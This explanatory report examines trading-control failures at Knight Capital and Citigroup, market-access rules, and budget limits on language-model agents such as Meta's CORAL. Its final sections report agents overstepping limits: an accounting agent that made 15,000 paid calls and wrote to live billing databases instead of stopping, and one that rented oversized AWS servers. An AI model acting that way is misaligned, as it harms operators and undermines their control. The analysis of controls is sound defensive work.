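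SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when an order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which would start on August 1. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

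When orders with the flag arrived on August 1, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg. Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent orders for 100 at a time. The new code would stop after ten trades, but Power Peg would keep going. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to SMARS.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning.

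### Checks in the wrong place

Knight checked for mistaken orders at several points before they reached SMARS, including in its customer interface. Those checks couldn't help because the customers' orders were valid and the fault was in SMARS. Knight had no adequate check on what SMARS sent to the market.

The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the shares already traded plus those in open orders should never exceed 1,000. This check wouldn't need a forecast or a carefully chosen dollar threshold.

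A price limit stopped SMARS from buying at more than 9.5% above the best available price at the time it received the customer's order, or selling at more than 9.5% below. But the limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, such as the 212 orders.

The price limit would probably have helped only partly even if it had covered these orders. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made up over half of the trading. In many of the other stocks, the router could have kept trading without reaching the limit. A price limit also doesn't restrict how many orders are sent at an acceptable price.

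### A $2 million limit with no block behind it

The unwanted shares collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position (shares held plus shares owed), but it hadn't connected the limit to any software that could stop orders.

Knight's final gross position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the $2 million limit. It grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The position may have grown more slowly at first, but even at a tenth of that rate it would have passed the limit in about eight seconds, before anyone could have worked out what was wrong.

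The table shows estimates of how much money a hard limit on the gross position could have saved. The estimates assume that the position grew steadily and that losses were proportional to its size.

| Hard limit | Time until it stops trading | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
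| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a limit set 500 times too high would have prevented 85% of the loss, so Knight could have left plenty of room for busy days and still had useful protection.

SMARS handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so a hard limit triggered by mistake could have interrupted many customers' orders. But that risk doesn't justify having no automatic stop.

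Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count unfilled orders. The firm had no overall capital limit that could block orders automatically.

Knight did have such limits in one group, where software automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded their loss limits. The firm therefore knew how to make a limit trigger a shutdown, but it hadn't done this for the router.

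### A monitor without limits or alarms

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions after trades had taken place. It had no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits for each account or trading group. Someone watching the 33 Account had to remember its $2 million limit to know that the account had exceeded it.

PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate that morning. An automatic stop connected to PMON would have used the same late data, so Knight needed a separate count of orders as they left the router.

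Senior staff noticed a large number of positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. But the account combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions had come from.

### The warning emails

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees about other orders for the new program, which were meant for trading before the opening. The emails named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

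Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

That conclusion benefits from hindsight, since a message that an unused function is disabled doesn't seem urgent. For the message to be useful, Knight would have needed a rule requiring someone to investigate it, or software that kept SMARS disconnected until someone had.

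### The first repair

Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and orders with the flag were still arriving, so more customer orders set off the same fault.

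Knight's old code had been safe only while no orders carried the flag, and the team restored it when orders still did. Disconnecting SMARS first would have stopped new trades from adding to the losses and given the team time to discover the problem. Going back to the previous version is still often sensible after a faulty update, and it worked when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model in 2025.

### What Knight's reviews missed

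Knight had reviewed its controls when the market access rule took effect and concluded that they complied. In the review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON couldn't block an order.

Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It made several changes to that system and its testing checklist, but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for different reasons.

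In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the first case under the market access rule. Daniel Hawke, who led the agency's market abuse unit, said brokers should consider each component of their systems and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions". By then Knight had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Missing checks and loose thresholds since Knight

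In several later cases, a programming error let orders skip a check. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker whose software was supposed to pause any order larger than 40% of a stock's average daily volume. Orders sent within the firm were exempt, but a coding error also exempted one trading algorithm whose orders went to public exchanges.

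In January 2023 the algorithm sent an order for 140,000 shares, or 384% of the average daily volume. The price fell from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute, and Nasdaq canceled 76 trades. At 13 cents a share the order was worth about $18,000, so only a very low limit on its dollar value would have stopped it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees US brokers, found a similar gap at the broker Instinet. FINRA (2026) reported that a coding problem let some orders exceed a client's total credit limit when a trader chose the trading venue by hand and included instructions for dividing the shares between accounts. In February 2026, Instinet agreed to pay a total of $1.2 million for this problem and for failures to watch for market manipulation.

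In other cases the check worked, but the threshold was too high. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker that set its volume limit at 500% of a stock's average daily volume. If a stock normally traded 100,000 shares a day, the limit allowed an order for 500,000. The firm later cut the limit to 30%, or 30,000 shares in this example.

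FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* identifies the firm as TD Securities, which had taken over the broker Cowen. Until July 2025, the firm also lacked a proper system for reviewing the soft blocks that its traders overrode. According to FindKnowDo, Cowen had told four regulatory bodies in 2023 settlements that it had fixed or was fixing these problems, but it had not. FX News Group reports instead that neither firm had a relevant disciplinary history. The $85,000 fine gives a large broker little incentive to keep its promises.

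### Liquidnet's alerts

The SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025) describes a limit that, like Knight's, could report a problem but not stop it. Liquidnet, which runs private trading venues, gave nearly all of one group of customers a credit limit of $1 billion from at least 2019 until 2023, regardless of their finances.

An alert appeared when a customer's orders reached 80% of the limit. But the system didn't count earlier orders when checking whether to block later ones. A customer that had already traded $900 million could trade another $125 million without a second alert, even though that brought the total to $1.025 billion.

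Liquidnet knew about this gap by 2020 at the latest and fixed it in early 2023. Its chief executive signed certificates of compliance in both years, and the firm told some customers that its controls would block orders over the limit. Knight's chief executive had also signed a certificate, but it mistakenly said only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Signing a certificate gives executives a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show whether the software rejects an order over the limit.

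According to trading records, none of Liquidnet's customers exceeded the limit. The firm still agreed to pay a $5 million penalty, which also covered failures to protect customers' confidential information, according to Markets Media's *SEC Charges Liquidnet with Violations of Market Access Rule* (2025).

### How well the rule works

A broker can also break the rule by letting someone else control its checks. Lumb (2015), in *SEC Settles Proceedings Against High Frequency Trader for Market Structure Rule Violations*, reports that Latour Trading's parent company changed its software without Latour's knowledge. That change caused many of the 12.6 million orders that Latour sent in breach of market rules over almost four years. Latour paid more than $8 million.

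FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists faults it still finds at brokers. Some exclude certain order types from their price checks, as Knight had done. Others set unreasonable thresholds, or rely on several separate systems without considering a customer's total activity. Some raise a limit temporarily and don't make sure it is later restored. FINRA recommends covering every trading session and testing whether hard blocks work.

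These cases can't show how many brokers comply, because regulators publish failures and seldom hear about mistaken orders that checks block. None of the later cases described here involved a reported loss close to Knight's, so the rule may have helped. But similar faults still appear more than a decade later, including at firms that had reviewed their controls or promised to fix them.

Regulators were still bringing cases in 2026, and Cboe, an exchange operator, settled one with UBS Securities in August. But the SEC may become less active. GRIP's *Enforcement Watch* (2026) reported that the agency had signaled a shift toward cases involving actual harm and individual wrongdoers. Cases like Liquidnet's, in which no customer exceeded the limit, could then become rarer, and brokers would have less reason to fix a faulty check before it caused a loss.

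## Citigroup, 2022: trading limits that held in part

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Unlike Knight Capital, Citigroup had software that could block orders, and it stopped about 94% of the order. The firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated the error and traced it to a typing mistake. Neither mentioned machine learning. The algorithm that sold the shares followed a schedule based on past trading volumes.

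### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader wanted to offset part of the risk from a client's order by selling a basket of shares, which is a group of stocks traded in one instruction. Citigroup's order system let traders enter a basket's size either in dollars or in units of a stock index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks.

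The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed behind it was down, and instead of showing an error message, which would have been safer, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. That looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

### What each layer stopped

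| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system stop | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejects | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm starts selling | 284 | $189 billion |
| Later controls suspend | 242 | $163 billion |
| Trader cancels the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA's figures are approximate, so they don't add up exactly. The trading system rejected seven orders because data was missing and some markets were closed for a holiday, not because the orders were too large.

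The $1.4 billion of sales came from 283 of the 284 orders, because nearly all the suspended orders had been partly filled before they were stopped. Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but that was about 24 times the intended sale. The percentage looks good partly because the mistake was so large. At the same percentage, a $580 million mistake would have led to less than $2 million of sales.

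An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Prices dropped for only a few minutes. The regulators say that the fall coincided with Citigroup's sales, but not that the sales caused it. The timing suggests that the sales caused much of it, though some of the fall since the previous close may have come before them.

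### 711 warnings in one window

Before the orders left the order system, a window opened with 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, so the full list filled about 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were about hard limits and 646 about soft ones. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The override dismissed all the soft warnings at once.

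The most relevant warning came from a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket. The intended sale was well below that, so this warning should have revealed the mistake. But it was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no amount because the system lacked the market data to value the basket. Missing data had also weakened the trader's own check.

A final window did show the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

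Traders on this desk were used to such windows. In November 2020, one trader had closed a similar warning and sent orders with unintended price limits. The trader said the window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss warnings that are usually harmless, and may then dismiss an important one.

In its briefing on algorithmic trading, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft limit, such as re-entering the order's details. That might not have caught this mistake, because the trader believed 58 million was correct. Asking the trader to type the basket's total dollar value, as shown in the final window, would have been a better test.

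### No hard limit on the whole basket

The order system had hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares on each stock. These limits stopped more than half of the basket by value, but they couldn't control its total. With 349 stocks, the $2 billion limit allowed a basket of up to $698 billion.

The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000. The $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times that, too high to catch a small error. Even the $250 million limit that Citigroup introduced afterwards would allow up to $87 billion across 349 stocks. Keeping the basket below $4 billion would require a limit of about $11.5 million per stock, which could block legitimate large orders in a single company.

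A separate limit on the total avoids this problem. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have canceled the entire basket. At $4 billion, the limit was 69 times the intended sale, so it could have stopped this mistake without constraining trading on ordinary days.

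London also had a hard limit that blocked any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume. It applied to orders that traders sent directly to exchanges or outside brokers, but not to orders they sent through the algorithm. The FCA found that this limit would also have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup was already using two suitable limits elsewhere. Similarly, Knight had automatic loss limits in one trading group but not on its router.

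### Limits on the algorithm

The trader had chosen an algorithm that splits each order into smaller ones and places them over the day, following the stock's usual trading pattern. The gradual selling gave Citigroup time to cancel most of the basket. The algorithm based its schedule on historical volumes, so heavy trading that morning shouldn't have made it sell faster, unlike the selling program in the 2010 flash crash, which sped up as volume rose.

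But the schedule didn't cap the dollar amount sold each minute, so a larger order over the same period would sell faster. The intended basket, spread evenly until European exchanges closed at about 4:30 p.m. London time, would have sold at roughly $130,000 a minute. The mistaken one averaged about $100 million a minute.

Four controls suspended orders once selling had begun. A limit on how fast the system could send messages produced 234 suspension alerts, so it probably accounted for most of the 242 suspended orders. This limit needs only a count of messages, not price data or a prediction. The algorithm presumably reached it because it had to send many small orders to sell such large amounts.

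Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. It stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. In March 2020, staff had raised the threshold from 5% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile. The change was reasonable, since a tight limit would have kept interrupting valid orders, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next two years.

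The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales, but did not estimate by how much. When Citigroup raised the threshold, it could have set an expiry date so that the threshold would return to 5% unless someone renewed the change. FINRA has found the same failure to restore temporary limits at US brokers.

The trader could not release a suspended order, but staff who monitored the algorithm could.

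### How long it took to notice

At 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, the team that normally monitored these orders handed monitoring over to another desk because of scheduled leave. The team also had a vacancy that Citigroup had been trying to fill for a year.

Within six seconds, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The screen also showed that the orders came from one trader. The alerts didn't block anything, and the person covering the desk didn't pass them on. The covering desk usually monitored outside clients' orders. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called other trading desks and checked the news to find the cause.

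A separate risk team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 message-rate alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader canceled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake after opening a risk report at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The report should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would lose money if they rose, and that position was growing quickly.

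After several attempts, the trader canceled the basket at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the algorithm had started. The trader had taken about ten of those minutes to notice the mistake and more than three to cancel the basket. At the average rate of selling, Citigroup sold about $350 million of shares while the trader was trying to cancel.

An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. If the software had paused the basket after $200 million of sales, the selling would have ended in about two minutes, assuming it ran at the average rate. The loss would have been roughly $7 million if proportional to sales.

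### Earlier signs of trouble

In August 2020, Citigroup's auditors found that nobody monitored whether traders in the firm's European, Middle Eastern and African share business were right to override soft limits, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. That November, they judged only 61% of the controls they tested in the trader's business area effective, and 28 of the 31 controls were manual.

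Traders in another part of the firm could also change a limit meant to constrain them without getting approval, so it was not a hard limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 changes to the maximum order size in a system that quoted prices to clients. All of them needed a committee's approval, but the traders didn't know that. Only 31 changes raised the limit, so most were probably harmless.

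Engineers had turned off one check on the order router because another system already performed it. In May 2021 a software bug also turned off the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. When a client placed an order in one stock, the router sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange. It had created more than a million by the time staff stopped it.

The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did. Citigroup's monitoring depended on alerts from the disabled check, so it received none. A monitor that relies on the system it checks can fail when that system does, as also happened with Knight's late position data.

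The PRA also criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time. A test that sent an oversized basket through both the order system and the algorithm could have shown how much of it would reach an exchange and which alerts the monitoring teams would miss.

### Repairs and fines

Citigroup fixed several weaknesses within 11 days. It lowered the limit on each stock on May 5 and returned the price threshold to 5% on May 6. On May 13 it added a $4 billion hard limit on the whole basket and extended the 95% volume limit to orders sent through the algorithm.

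These limits would stop a repeat of the $444 billion mistake, but not every serious error. A mistaken basket of $3 billion would pass the basket limit, and its average order across 349 stocks would be less than $9 million, far below the new limit on each stock. The volume limit might stop some of the orders, depending on how heavily each stock normally trades. For the rest, Citigroup would still depend on soft warnings and the controls on the algorithm. A lower basket limit would catch more mistakes but also block more large trades that the desk may legitimately need.

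In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% reduction because the firm settled. The FCA said Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, described this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### What EU rules require

The EU's main law on investment firms, MiFID II, and a detailed standard called RTS 6 set the rules for algorithmic trading. Firms must set hard limits on their orders and messages, and must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, which the rules call "kill functionality". As at Citigroup, cancelling orders helps only once a person or software recognizes the problem.

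Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens. Each year, firms must review their systems and controls and write a report on whether they comply. They must also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The rules let firms choose the dollar thresholds for their hard limits, based on what they trade and how much risk they will accept.

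ESMA's February 2026 briefing, which its announcement calls "nonbinding", explains how ESMA expects national regulators to supervise compliance with these rules. The briefing followed a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which regulators began in response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Citigroup's mistaken orders had reached exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, among other countries. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices varied and weren't always robust.

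Several of ESMA's recommendations would address weaknesses like Citigroup's. Risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to a hard limit. Soft limits should have lower thresholds than hard ones, and several soft warnings at once should alert the monitoring staff. Firms should use data to choose their thresholds, record how often each limit takes effect, and test the limits again after a major change in market conditions. Regular reviews should also catch any limit that was raised in a crisis and is now too loose.

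ESMA asks firms to check the running total of the smaller orders an algorithm sends. This protects against an algorithm that keeps selling after it has filled the original order, as Knight's did. Citigroup lacked a limit one level higher, on a basket of 349 large orders, which a firm can leave unlimited even if it limits each order and all its pieces.

### What the EU briefing says about AI

MiFID II and RTS 6 don't specifically address AI, but they apply to firms that use it. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

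ESMA notes that some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to decide what to trade. Conventional algorithms then turn those decisions into orders, often without human approval. ESMA says firms should consider the risks when they design their pre-trade controls, but it doesn't propose separate limits for AI. A hard limit on an order's value works the same way whether the order comes from a person or a neural network, provided neither can change the limit.

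ESMA also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. Firms that test only after a single large change could miss a gradual shift, just as small losses can pass each of Spotify's release tests.

ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This could be difficult with a large neural network, and ESMA doesn't specify in the briefing what kind of explanation would be enough.

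UK firms still make limited use of AI for trading without human involvement, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey described in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026).

### British rules and reviews

Britain has its own version of RTS 6. It includes the kill switch requirement, and the FCA's Handbook adds further rules on algorithmic trading, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The PRA has separate rules for the banks and large investment firms it supervises.

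The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order over the limit couldn't leave the firm. Knight's check was in a worse place, upstream of the software that failed.

The review also found that some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for these controls, some compliance staff didn't understand them well, and some firms tested their algorithms in too few market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) says the regulator used attestations, or formal assurances, with two of the firms to make sure they improved.

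The results are encouraging but limited. The FCA relied on documents, data and meetings with a small sample of firms, and doesn't report sending test orders to see whether the limits worked. The review also wasn't about large banks such as Citigroup, whose orders pass through many connected systems.

On November 3, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls. The regulator had found failures that left gaps in monitoring undetected and gave banks trading positions they hadn't intended to take.

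## Language-model agents working under budgets

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. Meta uses one to adjust a live recommender, and separate software keeps its changes within a fixed budget. Elsewhere, agents have run up bills of thousands of dollars within hours because nothing stopped them from spending.

### How CORAL divides the work

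Large recommenders have many settings that engineers choose by hand and seldom revisit. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets a language model revise some of these settings every three days. On one video service, the settings cap how many candidate videos each source can add to the list that the recommender ranks. Some sources rely on a person's viewing history, and others on the content of the videos and the current context.

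Each three-day cycle follows the same steps:

1. Software collects figures for each source, such as how often its videos lead to engaged views.
2. The model reads these figures along with a record of the last three cycles, including its earlier settings and their measured effects.
3. The model proposes new settings, within a limit on how far each one may move.
4. A separate optimizer calculates the total cost. If the proposal exceeds the budget, the optimizer replaces it with the closest settings that don't.
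5. Another tool applies the settings to the live recommender, and engineers' A/B tests measure the effect.

Meta doesn't retrain the model between cycles. Any improvement comes from the record of what happened before.

Mathematicians call the fourth step a projection. If *x* is the proposal, *c*(*s*) is the amount of the budget that settings *s* would use, and *B* is the total budget, the optimizer finds the *s* closest to *x* for which *c*(*s*) ≤ *B*. Suppose three sources share a budget of 300 candidates, every candidate uses the same amount of it, and closeness is measured by straight-line distance.

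| Source | Current setting | Model's proposal | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 | 140 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Total | 300 | 330 | 300 |

The proposal is 30 over budget, so the optimizer takes 10 from each source. A proposal totaling 300 or less would go through unchanged.

This division of work makes sense because a language model can make arithmetic mistakes, while a simple program can reliably keep a total below 300. But the closest settings aren't always the best. If source C has the weakest videos, it would be better to make the whole cut of 30 candidates there. The projection uses only cost and distance, so it can't account for video quality.

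### Results on two services

On the video service, the model's first proposal slightly increased watch time but didn't significantly change the number of sessions (visits in which someone watches at least one video). Its second proposal moved more of the budget between sources and overcorrected, and the A/B test found no significant effect. After several more cycles, the model reached an allocation that raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no added serving cost.

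The team then let the model set separate allocations for different groups of users. For new users with little viewing history, it shifted the budget toward sources that don't need that history, and these users' sessions rose by 0.23%.

On another service, the model sets how much computing to use for each group of users by choosing among preset options that differ in how thoroughly the recommender searches and ranks. The first round covered only some of the groups and saved millions of dollars a year. The next round covered more groups and raised the annual savings by 44%, with no statistically significant change in engagement.

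Azhar and colleagues think the recovery from the neutral round shows the loop working as intended, with the model learning from a poor result. That is plausible, but three rounds are weak evidence, because a system that tried several allocations at random and kept the best would also tend to finish with a gain. The paper compares the model's choices with Meta's existing settings but not with those of a conventional optimizer using the same data, so we can't tell how much the language model contributed.

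"Statistically unchanged" engagement means only that the test found no clear loss, which is the weaker of the two standards Spotify uses for guardrails. The paper doesn't report how large a loss the test could rule out.

### What the budget guarantees

CORAL's optimizer keeps the planned operating cost within the budget whatever the model proposes. The actual cost can still exceed the budget if the planned cost is an underestimate. On the video service, the cost is the number of candidates, which software can count. On the other service, it is computing power, which varies with how many people visit and what they do. If Meta underestimated the cost of each treatment by 10%, a plan that fit a $1 million budget would cost about $1.1 million.

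The guarantee doesn't cover effects on users. A source of misleading videos could gain budget if its videos got more engaged views, because the optimizer checks only cost. Preventing this would require another constraint, such as YouTube's metric floors. Meta could add one, since CORAL lets the operator choose both the objective and the constraint.

Averages can also hide losses. The model reduces computing for groups whose engagement barely depends on it, so those people might get worse recommendations but visit just as often. Harm that takes weeks to appear will also go undetected in a three-day cycle with a nine-day memory.

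CORAL already applies changes without waiting for approval, while a person monitors its decisions and their effects. Meta plans to gradually replace this supervision with automated limits, including budget checks, limits on the size of each change and "safety constraints". The paper doesn't specify what these would measure. The safety constraints matter most because a budget check can't detect that recommendations have got worse, as a person can.

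Small changes can add up over many cycles, like the small losses in Spotify's releases, so the video service also keeps each source's budget within a fixed range.

The language model itself is cheap to run. Azhar and colleagues estimate that it costs tens of dollars in total for each deployment. The cost is predictable because a fixed program decides when to call the model. On the video service, the program calls it about ten times per cycle.

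### Limits on steps, time, tokens and money

A general-purpose agent has no such fixed schedule. The program that runs it, often called a harness, sends the model a task and a record of the work so far. The model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops it.

Long runs can get expensive quickly because providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word) and the harness may resend the whole record at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 2.55 million tokens over 50 steps and 10.1 million over 100, about four times as many for twice the steps. Harnesses can reduce the cost by summarizing old material, and providers often discount repeated text.

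Operators can limit an agent in several ways, and each leaves a gap.

| Limit | Who usually enforces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The harness | A single step that costs a lot |
| Time | The harness or the computer it runs on | Many paid requests in a short time, or rented servers left running |
| Tokens | The harness or the model provider | Charges from other services |
| Money | The model or cloud provider, or a payment account | Charges that arrive late |

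A limit in the harness can stop an action before it costs anything, but it works only if every action passes through the harness. A provider's limit covers every program that uses the same account, including any the operator has forgotten.

Providers also limit speed. According to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, Anthropic limits requests, tokens read and tokens written per minute through its API, the interface other programs use to access its Claude models. These limits don't cap total use, so an agent running continuously at 50 requests a minute could make 72,000 in a day.

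### Alerts and limits that stop requests

Like Google Cloud, OpenAI offers both alerts and caps. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a spending limit blocks requests only if the customer has switched on "Enforce a hard limit". Even then, a little extra usage can get through before the limit takes effect.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, with no standard cap for customers who negotiate their own terms. Customers can also set a lower limit. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a similar monthly limit for each workspace, a part of a customer's account.

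| Control | What happens when spending reaches it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | People get a notification and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail until the next month or until someone raises the limit |
| Anthropic tier cap | Requests fail until the next month, unless Anthropic grants a higher cap |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Requests fail until the stated date or until someone raises the limit |
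| Mistral workspace limit | Requests fail until the next billing period or until someone raises the limit |

OpenAI's spending controls have changed. When the company introduced monthly caps for projects in May 2024, it stated on its settings page that it would reject requests over the cap (Willison, 2024). A later description, quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, called the budget a "soft" threshold beyond which requests would continue. Customers who set a budget years ago therefore need to check whether it still blocks requests.

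A harness also has to detect when it has hit a spending limit. Anthropic returns error 429 when an agent sends requests too fast, and waiting a few seconds usually fixes that. It returns the same code when customers reach the spending cap for their tier, which may not reset for weeks. Reaching a limit the customer set normally produces error 400 instead, according to Anthropic. A harness that retries after every 429 could keep sending requests that cannot succeed. It should read the error message, save its work and alert someone.

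Providers can also raise a limit automatically. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, the company moves customers to higher usage tiers as their spending grows, and these tiers are separate from any hard limit a customer sets. *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) describes two Google customers who received large bills, partly because of automatic upgrades, after attackers obtained their API keys, the codes that let a program charge an account. Rod Danan was billed $10,138 in about 30 minutes. Charges to Isuru Fonseka's account reached about 17,000 Australian dollars while he slept, although he believed he had a $250 cap.

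Google's software had moved both accounts to higher tiers, with ceilings as high as $100,000, because of their payment history. Google refunded both customers after The Register reported on the charges. Thieves caused these bills, but a faulty agent could have spent up to the same ceilings.

### The $50,000 accounting agent

A financial company assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. In under an hour, the agent made more than 15,000 paid API calls, which cost about $50,000. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security division. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report for Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts the incident in detail.

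The agent came across a corrupted empty value in the accounts, and the tool it used to format the entry failed. It kept trying to correct the entry, making more paid calls each time, instead of stopping or asking a person for help. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and although no attacker was involved, it disrupted live transactions before anyone stopped it.

The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, and the agent made roughly 250 a minute. The table shows the estimated effect of different limits, assuming a steady rate and one paid call per step.

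| Limit | Calls made | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 50 | $170 |
| $500 hard limit | 150 | $500 |
| 10 minutes | 2,500 | $8,300 |
| $500 alert, with a response 30 minutes later | 7,650 | $25,500 |
| None | 15,000 | $50,000 |

A $500 limit would have stopped the agent in about 36 seconds if it had taken effect immediately. With a ten-minute delay in recording charges, the agent could have spent another $8,300. Anthropic's $200,000 cap would have been far too high to help.

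Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends checking a spending limit before each paid action and stopping an agent when it hits an error it can't resolve. Both would have helped, but a spending limit wouldn't have fully protected the databases, because an agent that makes only 150 calls can still write a wrong figure. Churchill therefore also suggests letting such an agent propose corrections for a person or a second check to apply. The affected company's name isn't public, so outsiders can't verify what limits it had.

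### Bills from other services

An agent can also spend money without using many tokens. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator asked it to scan a small hobbyist network. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), with 48 processors each, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill was $6,531 after 24 hours, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

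A token limit would have done little here, since the agent needed only a few instructions to rent the servers. Stopping the agent wouldn't necessarily have stopped the charges either, because rented servers keep running until someone shuts them down. The operator needed a spending limit at AWS, or a rule requiring a person to approve any new server.

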